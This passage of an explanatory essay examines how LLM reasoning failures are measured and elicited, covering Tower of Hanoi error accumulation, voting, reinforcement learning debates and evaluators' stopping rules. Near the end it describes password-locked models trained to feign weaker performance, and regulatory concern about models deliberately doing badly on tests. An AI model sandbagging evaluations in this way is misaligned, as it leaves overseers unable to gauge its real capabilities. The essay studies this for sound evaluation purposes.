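They reject the idea that the long answers themselves cause the collapse, partly because the first error comes early, typically within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 moves for ten disks. This rules out the output limit as the cause, but it is also what we would expect from accumulated error. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time makes its first mistake at around move 100 on average, however long the puzzle is. They also observed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, which a constant error rate does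 not predict. The model may have stopped working through the moves on the larger puzzle, as the critic who repeated the test observed.

Their other reason is that R1 still collapsed at temperature zero. This shows that a model can fail without random sampling, but a model can choose wrongly at some steps without any randomness. The test is also weak because there is only one eight-disk puzzle, and at temperature zero a model should give nearly the same answer to it every time, so 25 attempts amount to little more than one. A model that succeeds 18% of the time with sampling would probably fail that one attempt.

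Stronger evidence for accumulated error comes from *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), which tested a much simpler algorithm. Models had to list the opening moves for ten disks using a rule based on binary numbers. When the number of a move is written in binary, the position of the first 1 from the right gives the disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so disk 3 moves. As the number of moves grew, accuracy fell as it would if small random errors were building up. The good fit doesn't exclude every other explanation, but the rule left the models almost nothing to work out.

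Models failed River Crossing at three pairs because they had trouble with the individual decisions, not because small errors accumulated. The three-pair puzzle takes 11 moves, and a model with 99.3% accuracy per move would complete all of them about 93% of the time.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The calculation with $p^n$ assumes that a mistake at one step has no effect on the next. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning. The prompt gave a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total.

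If errors were independent, the number of steps a model could complete with success rate $s$ would be

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a short test, therefore lets the system complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

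In practice the models did much worse than that. Qwen3-32B, answering without intermediate reasoning, was almost perfect on the first step but had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The models did worse at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. With an error-free history, the largest models were still nearly perfect at that turn, so the length of the conversation alone couldn't explain their decline.

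Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more. Larger models were no less prone to it. Hiding older turns helped, but asking models to check their previous answers had mixed results.

The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models when thinking was switched on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer rather than a likely continuation. The models' reasoning also didn't refer back to earlier answers. Treating errors as independent is therefore a poor assumption for a model that answers directly, though a better one for a model that reasons afresh at each turn.

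The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, these results would mean an accuracy per step of about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.8% for Gemini. A difference of about 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step can therefore produce an eighteenfold difference in length.

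Sinha and colleagues conclude that people have mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning. This is convincing for the Tower of Hanoi, since the models knew the plan and followed it correctly for many moves. A sceptic can reply that keeping to a plan is part of reasoning, and that a person who notices an error doesn't become more likely to make another. The conclusion also doesn't extend to River Crossing, where a model has to find the plan first.

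### Early commitment and lasting uncertainty

Errors within a single answer can also depend on each other. In June 2026, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues distinguished two ways a chain of thought goes wrong in *How Language Models Fail*. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong approach early and follows it to the end. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles on an approach, and uncertainty builds up throughout.

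To distinguish early commitment to a wrong answer from persistent uncertainty, researchers measured how evenly a model's probabilities were spread over possible next tokens. They then tried to predict wrong answers from these measurements, using either the opening of the chain of thought or all of it. If the opening predicts failure better than the whole, the later text adds only noise, which suggests that the model had already committed to an answer. They found this pattern in 14 of 23 combinations of models and question sets, and persistent uncertainty in the other nine. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several sizes of Qwen3.5.

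The distinction is useful, but the evidence for it is modest. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, predictions from the opening scored an average of only 0.013 higher than predictions from the whole text in the committed cases. Thoria and colleagues stress that the difference was positive in all 14 of those cases, but they had identified the cases by that positive difference. Their questions were in mathematics, science and programming, so nobody knows how often either type occurs in long puzzles.

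If committed failures are common, $p^n$ misdescribes them. In these failures, the model makes one bad choice near the start and then carries it out competently, so greater accuracy in the later steps wouldn't help.

### When voting helps

A common remedy for unreliable answers is to ask several times and take the most frequent answer. Suppose each attempt is right 90% of the time, independently, and all the wrong attempts agree. The majority of three is then right with probability

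$$0.9^3+3\times0.9^2\times0.1=0.972$$

GPT-5 was right on 7 of 10 attempts at the car-wash question. If each attempt independently has a 70% chance of being right, taking the majority answer from three attempts would raise accuracy to about 78%. That is the chance that all three are right (0.7³, about 34%) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3, about 44%).

Voting makes things worse when the most common answer is wrong. If each attempt is right 40% of the time and there is only one wrong answer, three votes lower the success rate to 35%, and 101 votes lower it to about 2%. GPT-5.2 at default settings chose "walk" ten times out of ten, so a vote would only make its answer look more certain. (If the wrong answers are all different, a right answer with 40% of the votes can still win.)

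Voting is therefore a rough test of the kind of failure, because it removes most scattered errors but not a consistent one. Thoria and colleagues argue that committed failures survive voting for this reason. However, in their own trial with 15 attempts per question, disagreement between attempts revealed failures about as well in the one model they classed as committed as in the two they didn't. An early commitment in one attempt may not recur in the next.

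### A million steps without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used voting to solve one of Apple's puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, with 20 disks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reports that GPT-4.1 mini, a small model with no reasoning mode, completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

Each call to the model handled one move. The prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position. A program then passed that position to a new call, without the earlier conversation.

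For every move, the program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of all the others. If $k$ is the required lead and there is one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

If each call is 99.9% accurate, taking a single vote per move would give practically no chance of finishing the task. Requiring the chosen move to lead by two votes would raise the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three would raise it to about 99.9%. The required lead grows only slowly with the length of the task, so much longer tasks are possible in principle.

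The program also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, a check that doesn't use the correct answer. Long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding the long ones also reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. A few steps remained unusually hard for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

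Sinha and colleagues had tried voting on their running-total task with Gemma3 12B, but it helped very little. One likely reason is that the model still saw its earlier answers, so a wrong total could affect every later vote. Meyerson and colleagues removed that history before counting any votes.

The method requires the right answer to be the most common one at every step, and some puzzles don't meet that condition. *LEAD* (2026) compares the Tower of Hanoi with Checker Jumping. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step. In Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour it was wrong more than half the time on a few steps. GPT-5.2 had the same trouble with 15 of each colour. That puzzle takes 255 moves, the same number as the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. The errors were consistent,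 so extra votes didn't help.

These hard steps differed between models, which counts against the idea that no language model can do them, and combining several models' votes might solve them. But GPT-5.2 alone fails more than half of its attempts at such a step, so these failures can't be explained by small random errors adding up.

### Whether the ability belongs to the model

GPT-4.1 mini solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks only as part of a larger system. A program divided the task into moves, kept track of the position, threw out suspicious answers and counted the votes. People supplied the strategy, although Meyerson and colleagues note that models most often suggest the same one when given none. They distinguish insight, which is finding a plan, from execution, which is carrying it out, and say they tested only execution. They leave the question of whether models really reason to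 philosophers.

A defender can compare the program to pen and paper, as with a chain of thought. The comparison is fair for storing the positions of the disks, but it works less well for dividing up the task, because deciding on the next step is often the hardest part of a problem. An ordinary program could also solve this puzzle in a few lines without a language model.

It took the whole arrangement to complete the million moves. The model itself can apply a stated rule to a stated position, with an error rate of around one in a thousand. This shows that no single step in a long Hanoi solution is too hard for a small model, but not that the model could keep its place through a thousand moves in one reply, as Apple's test required.

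### A proof about answers without steps

Merrill and Sabharwal's mathematical result, that a model answering in a single pass cannot solve some problems, follows from the design of language models. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed number of layers before producing each token. A longer problem gives the model more text to process in parallel but no more layers, so a model that must answer at once can't take more sequential steps when the problem needs them.

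Computer scientists describe this limit with circuits made of simple units that each check whether enough of their inputs are on. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of units. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰.

As Sinha and colleagues explain, adding a list of numbers is in TC⁰, but multiplying a chain of 2×2 matrices (small grids of numbers) is in general thought to need more layers as the chain grows. If so, no transformer can multiply chains of every length in a single pass, whatever its training. This depends on the class of problems TC¹ being larger than TC⁰, which mathematicians believe but haven't proved.

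The argument no longer applies once the model writes intermediate steps, because the model then runs through all its layers again for every token. The argument also doesn't explain failures on short problems. Without written steps, none of the models that Sinha and colleagues tested could multiply even two matrices, but a large enough transformer could in principle do that fixed amount of work in one pass. Theory also doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six numbers without written steps. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, added more than 100.

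## How much help a model must be given before an ability is called absent

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never got the car-wash question right when Jo asked it plainly, and always got it right with his longest prompt. The prompt may have revealed an ability the model already had, or it may have supplied the missing part of the reasoning. The same uncertainty applies to all elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, repeated attempts, tools or further training.

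A tester needs a control to tell whether help revealed an ability the model already had or supplied one it lacked. One option is to give the same kind of help with the useful content removed. Another is to give the same help to a system that certainly lacks the ability.

| Help | How it could supply the ability | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt | It hints at the answer, or at the step the model missed | A prompt of similar length with no advice in it, and a matching question with the opposite answer |
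| Repeated attempts | A guess eventually hits the answer | The success rate of pure guessing, and a check of the reasoning behind the right answers |
| Further training | The training examples teach the method | The same training on a model that lacks the ability, or training with meaningless rewards |

### Prompts that contain no answer

The best-known helpful prompt dates from 2022, when Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic word problems. On one set of problems, the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. The sentence was the same for every problem, so it couldn't have contained any of the answers. When the researchers instead added an unrelated remark about a good restaurant nearby, the model scored 17.5%, so extra words alone did not help.

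Telling a model to go step by step is useless if it can't do the steps. The instruction does suggest a method, though, so a strict sceptic could count it as help with the reasoning.

It isn't even clear that the model treats the sentence as advice. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout part of the training data for Olmo-3-7B, a model whose developers publish that data. After this training, the instruction "Think duck duck goose" gave a score of 17% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. "Think step by step" gave 15%. With unedited data, the nonsense phrase gave only 6%. (All these scores are low partly because the researchers ran a shortened version of the training.)

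The phrase "duck duck goose" contains no mathematical information. It worked because it had replaced "step by step" in the training text, so it brought out a way of writing that the model had already learned. This is good evidence that a prompt can reveal an ability without supplying it. It also partly supports the sceptic, because it means that whether a model reasons can depend on an arbitrary choice of words.

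A prompt that tells the model what to look for, such as a warning that the task may be impossible, is harder to defend. A test that uses one needs the paired questions described earlier, since the model may start reporting the problem even where it doesn't exist.

### Right answers by guessing

Letting a model try again is also a form of help. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. A system that picks at random among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. Success after many attempts may therefore reflect either a rare ability or random guessing.

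The chance of guessing correctly is easy to work out for a multiple-choice question but less obvious for an open one. Many studies use problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts, and a model that can rule out some numbers would do better. A high score with a thousand attempts at each problem is therefore weak evidence of mathematical ability until someone has read the solutions.

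### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Repeated attempts became central to a dispute about what training does for reasoning models. Developers can take a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and train it by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and the training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. This clearly raises scores, but the dispute is over whether it gives the model new abilities or makes it use old ones more often.

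*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Both got the same zero-shot prompt. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems with a lot of physics, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did.

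Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. Training raises the chance to 90% on seven of them but lowers it to zero on the other three. The average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 63%. With 128 attempts at each problem, however, the base model solves practically all ten and the trained model solves only seven.

Yue and colleagues concluded that a model given this training gets better at finding solutions it could already find but loses some others. On one set of AIME problems, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. The base model also assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems.

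To check whether the base model had merely guessed, the researchers read its solutions to the 25 hardest school-level problems it had got right at least once. For 24 of them, they found sound reasoning in at least one solution. They found the same for five of six AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. The programming results need less checking, because a program that passes a full set of tests is rarely a lucky guess. These checks make it hard to dismiss the whole result as guessing, though the number of AIME problems is very small.

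#### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues applied the same check on a much larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. The base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version when only the answer counted, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under the stricter scoring, the trained version stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, up to 1,024 attempts. The base model can't have memorized the 2025 problems, because they came out after its training.

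The advantage didn't appear on every problem set. On two easier sets the base model soon solved the problems properly too, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. A fairly small language model judged the reasoning, though the researchers ran it several times on each solution and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Leniency can't explain the gap, because accepting bad reasoning would mostly have helped the base model. Excessive strictness might, because the judge had to reject incomplete reasoning, and a base model may skip steps that a trained one writes out.

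Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Suppose a share $p_c$ of a model's attempts use sound reasoning. Sound attempts reach the right answer with probability $\alpha$, and flawed ones with a lower probability $\beta$. The average reward is then

$$\mu = p_c\,\alpha + (1-p_c)\,\beta$$

The training strengthens attempts in proportion to how far their reward exceeds this average. With $p_c = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the average is 0.42. Sound attempts exceed it by 0.48 and flawed ones fall short by 0.12. Sound reasoning therefore becomes more common even though nobody checks the reasoning.

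The argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that training adds an ability. If $p_c$ is zero, the model never produces sound reasoning for training to strengthen. So Wen and colleagues can be right that training improves reasoning even if, as Yue and colleagues argue, the improvement starts from something the base model could already do.

#### Why the score over many attempts falls

If a model scores lower over many attempts after training, that doesn't prove it has learned nothing new, because losses on some problems can outweigh gains on others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that the usual training makes such losses likely. During training, the model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, its chance of solving that problem on any attempt is probably around one in eight, so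 it is already almost certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't improve the 256-attempt score, but it keeps pushing the model towards a few favoured solutions.

In a training run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the score on a single attempt, averaged over two sets of test problems, rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems. Over the same period, the score on 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

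Chen and colleagues then trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. On difficult tests, the trained model scored higher than the base model when each was allowed 256 attempts per problem. This refutes the idea that reinforcement learning can only narrow the range of problems a model can solve. But since all eight attempts at each training problem had failed, the training could presumably only discourage wrong solutions. It may have made the model search more widely without teaching it any particular solution. Yue and colleagues could still describe that as drawing out abilities the base model already had.

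Their other evidence is weaker. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. But a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 8% of the time, so some of these problems were probably solvable from the start.

#### A puzzle no model had seen

The best evidence for a new ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adapted Manufactoria, an old browser game in which the player builds a machine that sorts robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They invented a programming notation for the game and wrote new puzzles, so the puzzles could not have been in any model's training data. Qwen3-4B made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles of one type and solved none of them.

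Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because the model made no successful attempts to reinforce. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed. This helped initially, but progress stalled with almost no complete solutions. They then rewarded only complete solutions, and for about 450 more training steps the model still succeeded less than 1% of the time. After that, its success rate rose sharply, and by the end it solved all 100 test puzzles.

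For practical purposes, the training supplied the ability. The data don't rule out that the base model had a tiny chance of success all along, since 12,800 failures are consistent with an average success rate of about 0.02%. But a person who needed thousands of tries to solve a puzzle once would not claim to know how to solve it.

Sun and colleagues also tested how far such learning carries over, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. Trained models coped with harder versions and new combinations of familiar tasks, but did much worse when a task needed a different kind of solution.

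#### When practice becomes a new ability

The two sides may be closer than their titles imply. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that errors accumulate over a long solution, so making each step more reliable can bring a previously unreachable solution within reach. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a 20-step solution about 0.08% of the time. At 95% per step, it does so 36% of the time. The model could already produce each step before the training, but it hardly ever got all 20 right in one attempt. One researcher can call this sharpening an old skill and another can call it gaining a new one, but both would expect the same scores.

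According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training helps when a model's most common answer is already right and does harm when the right answer is present but less common. Voting has the same weakness. The length of training may matter too. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training can narrow the range of problems a model solves, while prolonged training can widen it. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the dispute unresolved but suggests that training mostly improves performance where the base model already succeeds and may add some ability near the limit of what that model can do.

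That summary fits the experiments best, but they all used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Outsiders can't repeat them on the base models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

### Models that know how but not when

If a base model can already carry out the steps of good reasoning, reinforcement learning might mainly teach it when to use them. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by trying to make base models reason without retraining them.

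The researchers first sorted the sentences a reasoning model writes into between 5 and 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal, based on the model's internal activity while it wrote them. For each kind, they then found a pattern of numbers that, when added to the base model's internal activity, pushes it towards writing that kind of sentence. Finally, they let the base model solve problems and compared its next token with the one the reasoning model would have written. Where the two differed, they used the reasoning model's internal activity to choose which pattern to add.

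The results depended on how the reasoning model had been trained. Some models were trained with reinforcement learning and others by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-32B on school-level problems (GSM8K) and on MATH-500.

| Reasoning model's training | Test | Base model | Base model with pushes | Reasoning model | Share of gap closed |
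|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | MATH-500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Distillation | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| Distillation | MATH-500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across four model sizes and three tests, the pushes closed about 76% of the gap between base models and those trained with reinforcement learning. For distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues report 11%, although that figure seems to include a model trained with both methods. The four purely distilled models average about 8.5%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already carry out, while distillation teaches new steps. Yue and colleagues had also found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, let a model solve problems the base model could not.

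An obvious worry is that the pushes supply the reasoning. The researchers built them to imitate the reasoning model's next token, and that model stays involved throughout. Random pushes of the same size made the base model worse than no help at all, which shows that the content of the pushes matters but doesn't show where the ability came from. The comparison with distillation is more reassuring. The same procedure did little there, so it can't be enough by itself to turn any base model into a good reasoner. (Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the method may simply work less well on distilled models.)

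"Mainly" is also too strong for the harder problems. For the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, the pushes closed only about half of the gap on the MATH problems. The rest of the gap may come from better timing that the method failed to capture, or from something the base model lacked.

Wang and colleagues got a similar result with far less help. They fixed the first two tokens of Olmo-3-7B's reply, a full stop with two line breaks and then the word "Okay", and let the base model write the rest. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. Some other openings made the replies even longer but lowered the score, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. Reinforcement learning had raised the probability that the model would begin this way on its own from 14% to 65%.

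Two tokens that are the same for every problem can't contain a solution, so this is a very clear case of revealing an ability. But the base model's training data already included artificial examples of step-by-step reasoning, 83% of which began with "Okay". The researchers found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B. So the claim that base models can reason holds only for particular models, and depends on what their developers put in the training data.

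### Recovering an ability that somebody hid

In all these experiments, nobody knows beforehand what the model can really do. Researchers can get around this problem by hiding an ability on purpose and then testing whether elicitation recovers it. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues did this in 2024 with password-locked models. They trained a model to perform like a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password, and then tried to recover the full performance without the password.

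Further training on a small number of good solutions often recovered most of the hidden ability, and training on one kind of problem could unlock the ability to solve others. When researchers had no good solutions to train on, reinforcement learning often worked too, provided the locked model occasionally succeeded. Prompts have been less dependable, and later researchers have found ways to make hidden abilities harder to elicit. So a failure that persists after some clever prompting is modest evidence that the ability is absent, and one that persists after training on good examples is considerably stronger evidence.

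These models probably make elicitation look easier than it is, because the researchers created the obstacle with a little training and a little more can remove it. An ability that a model never learned to connect with the right situations may be harder to bring out.

#### Learning from a few examples and being taught

Training can also create an ability, as it did with the Manufactoria puzzles, so success after training doesn't necessarily show that the ability was there before. The number of training examples helps distinguish the two cases. Ten solved chess problems can't turn a beginner into a strong player, but they may be enough to get a strong player who has been losing on purpose to stop. If a model goes from complete failure to expert performance after ten examples, it must have already had most of what it needed.

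The amount of information in the examples should be compared with the amount the ability requires. Suppose someone invents an operation in which 2 ★ 3 = 7 and 4 ★ 1 = 9, meaning twice the first number plus the second. A handful of examples can teach the whole rule, so learning it quickly is not evidence of hidden knowledge. In the Manufactoria experiment, by contrast, the model practised on 742 puzzles for hundreds of training steps, which clearly amounts to extensive instruction.

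To check whether examples taught a model an ability or revealed one it already had, a tester can give the same examples to a second model that lacks the ability, perhaps because it is much smaller or has never seen the subject. If the second model improves just as much, the first model learned the ability from the examples. The tester should also use new problems that need the ability but don't resemble the examples.

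Another control is to reward models at random during training. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which some models still got better at reasoning. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the training must have brought out habits the models already had. Venhoff and colleagues cite another experiment, in which training on a single well-chosen problem markedly improved a model's reasoning, even though one problem is far too little to teach mathematics.

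### What a run of failures rules out

Sooner or later a tester who keeps failing will want to say that the ability is absent. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, it fails $n$ independent attempts in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual convention is to rule out any $p$ that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains possible is then

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

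| Failures in a row | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

In Opper's test, 33 models failed all ten attempts, which is still consistent with a success rate of about one in four. Even a thousand failures are consistent with a success rate of 0.3%, and at that rate another thousand attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time.

The attempts also have to be independent, and repeated attempts at temperature zero are not. If the thousand attempts are ten tries at each of a hundred questions, the 0.3% applies to the average over the questions, and the model could still succeed 20% of the time on one of them.

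The figure's main limitation is that it applies to only one configuration, so a tester with a fixed budget usually learns more by trying another configuration than by repeating the same failing prompt.

#### Facts a model never states

A success rate near zero doesn't even show that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who someone is married to or which company made a product. Each model answered every question a thousand times.

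The researchers also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was correct. They trained it on separate questions, so it couldn't have stored the test answers itself. They then tested how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones, compared with rankings based on the probabilities the model gives to its own words. The classifier did better in all three models, by 40% on average, with a range from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The researchers call this difference hidden knowledge.

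For 56% of the questions, all thousand of the model's answers were wrong. The researchers added the right answer to each list and ran the classifier again. For 9% of all the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it.

Ranking an added right answer first is recognition, which is easier than recall. Many people who can't remember an author's name would pick it out of a list, and whether they knew it depends on what counts as knowing. The added answer also came from a database while the others came from the model, so a difference in style might have helped the classifier. But a right answer would rarely come first among many by chance. The finding is good evidence that something in these models favoured the right answer and that sampling almost never produced it.

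The study covers small models and isolated facts. It does not show that models also have hidden chains of reasoning that a classifier could find in the same way, because a model has to carry out a chain of reasoning, not just store it as it does a fact. But the study's lesson about claims of absence also applies to reasoning. A thousand failures only put an upper limit on how often the model will give the answer, and to conclude more than that, a tester has to look inside the model or train it.

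### When evaluators may stop

A tester can always try one more prompt, so organizations that test models for dangerous abilities need some rule for stopping. They have good reason to try hard first. Gringras and Salahshoor report that METR found larger differences between ways of eliciting a model than between versions of it, on some tasks that require a model to act through software. They also show how small shortcomings could add up. If a test falls short in nine separate respects, such as the prompt, the tools and the reasoning setting, and each costs 5% of the best possible performance, the model shows only 63% of what it can do. At 10% each, it shows 39%. (The calculation assumes that the losses are independent, which they admit is a simplification.)

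METR's 2024 guidelines on elicitation base the stopping rule on the kind of failure that remains. They separate real failures from spurious ones, which a modest amount of extra work could remove. A refusal or a wrongly formatted command is spurious, while a plan that makes no sense is more likely to be real. METR recommends that testers fix the spurious failures as far as they can, allow for those that are left, and add a safety margin for improvements that other people may find later. This is sensible, but it relies on testers to judge which failures are real, which is what sceptics and defenders disagree about.

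The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a protocol for elicitation experiments in 2025. Under the protocol, testers treat a new prompt or tool as an experimental treatment, comparing it with a baseline and trying it on tasks that weren't used to develop it. Without such separate tasks, a tester who tries a hundred prompts and reports the best one will overstate the model's ability, partly through luck. Gringras and Salahshoor add that the institute considers a single result meaningful only alongside results from other models and other elicitation methods.

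The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to evaluate their most capable models with the best available elicitation methods, including further training where appropriate, and to reduce the risk that a model deliberately does badly. The elicitation must at least match what potential misusers could realistically achieve, as well as the tools and settings that ordinary users are expected to have.

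Evaluators can stop once they have tried as hard as the likely misuser could, without settling whether the ability is "really" there. If that misuser is a small criminal group, they have to match what the group could do on a limited budget. If it's a government with its own researchers and computing power, a few weeks of prompting won't be enough. The weakness of this approach is that evaluators test a model before its release, and once a company has published the model's parameters, anyone can keep training it for years with methods that didn't exist at the time of the test.
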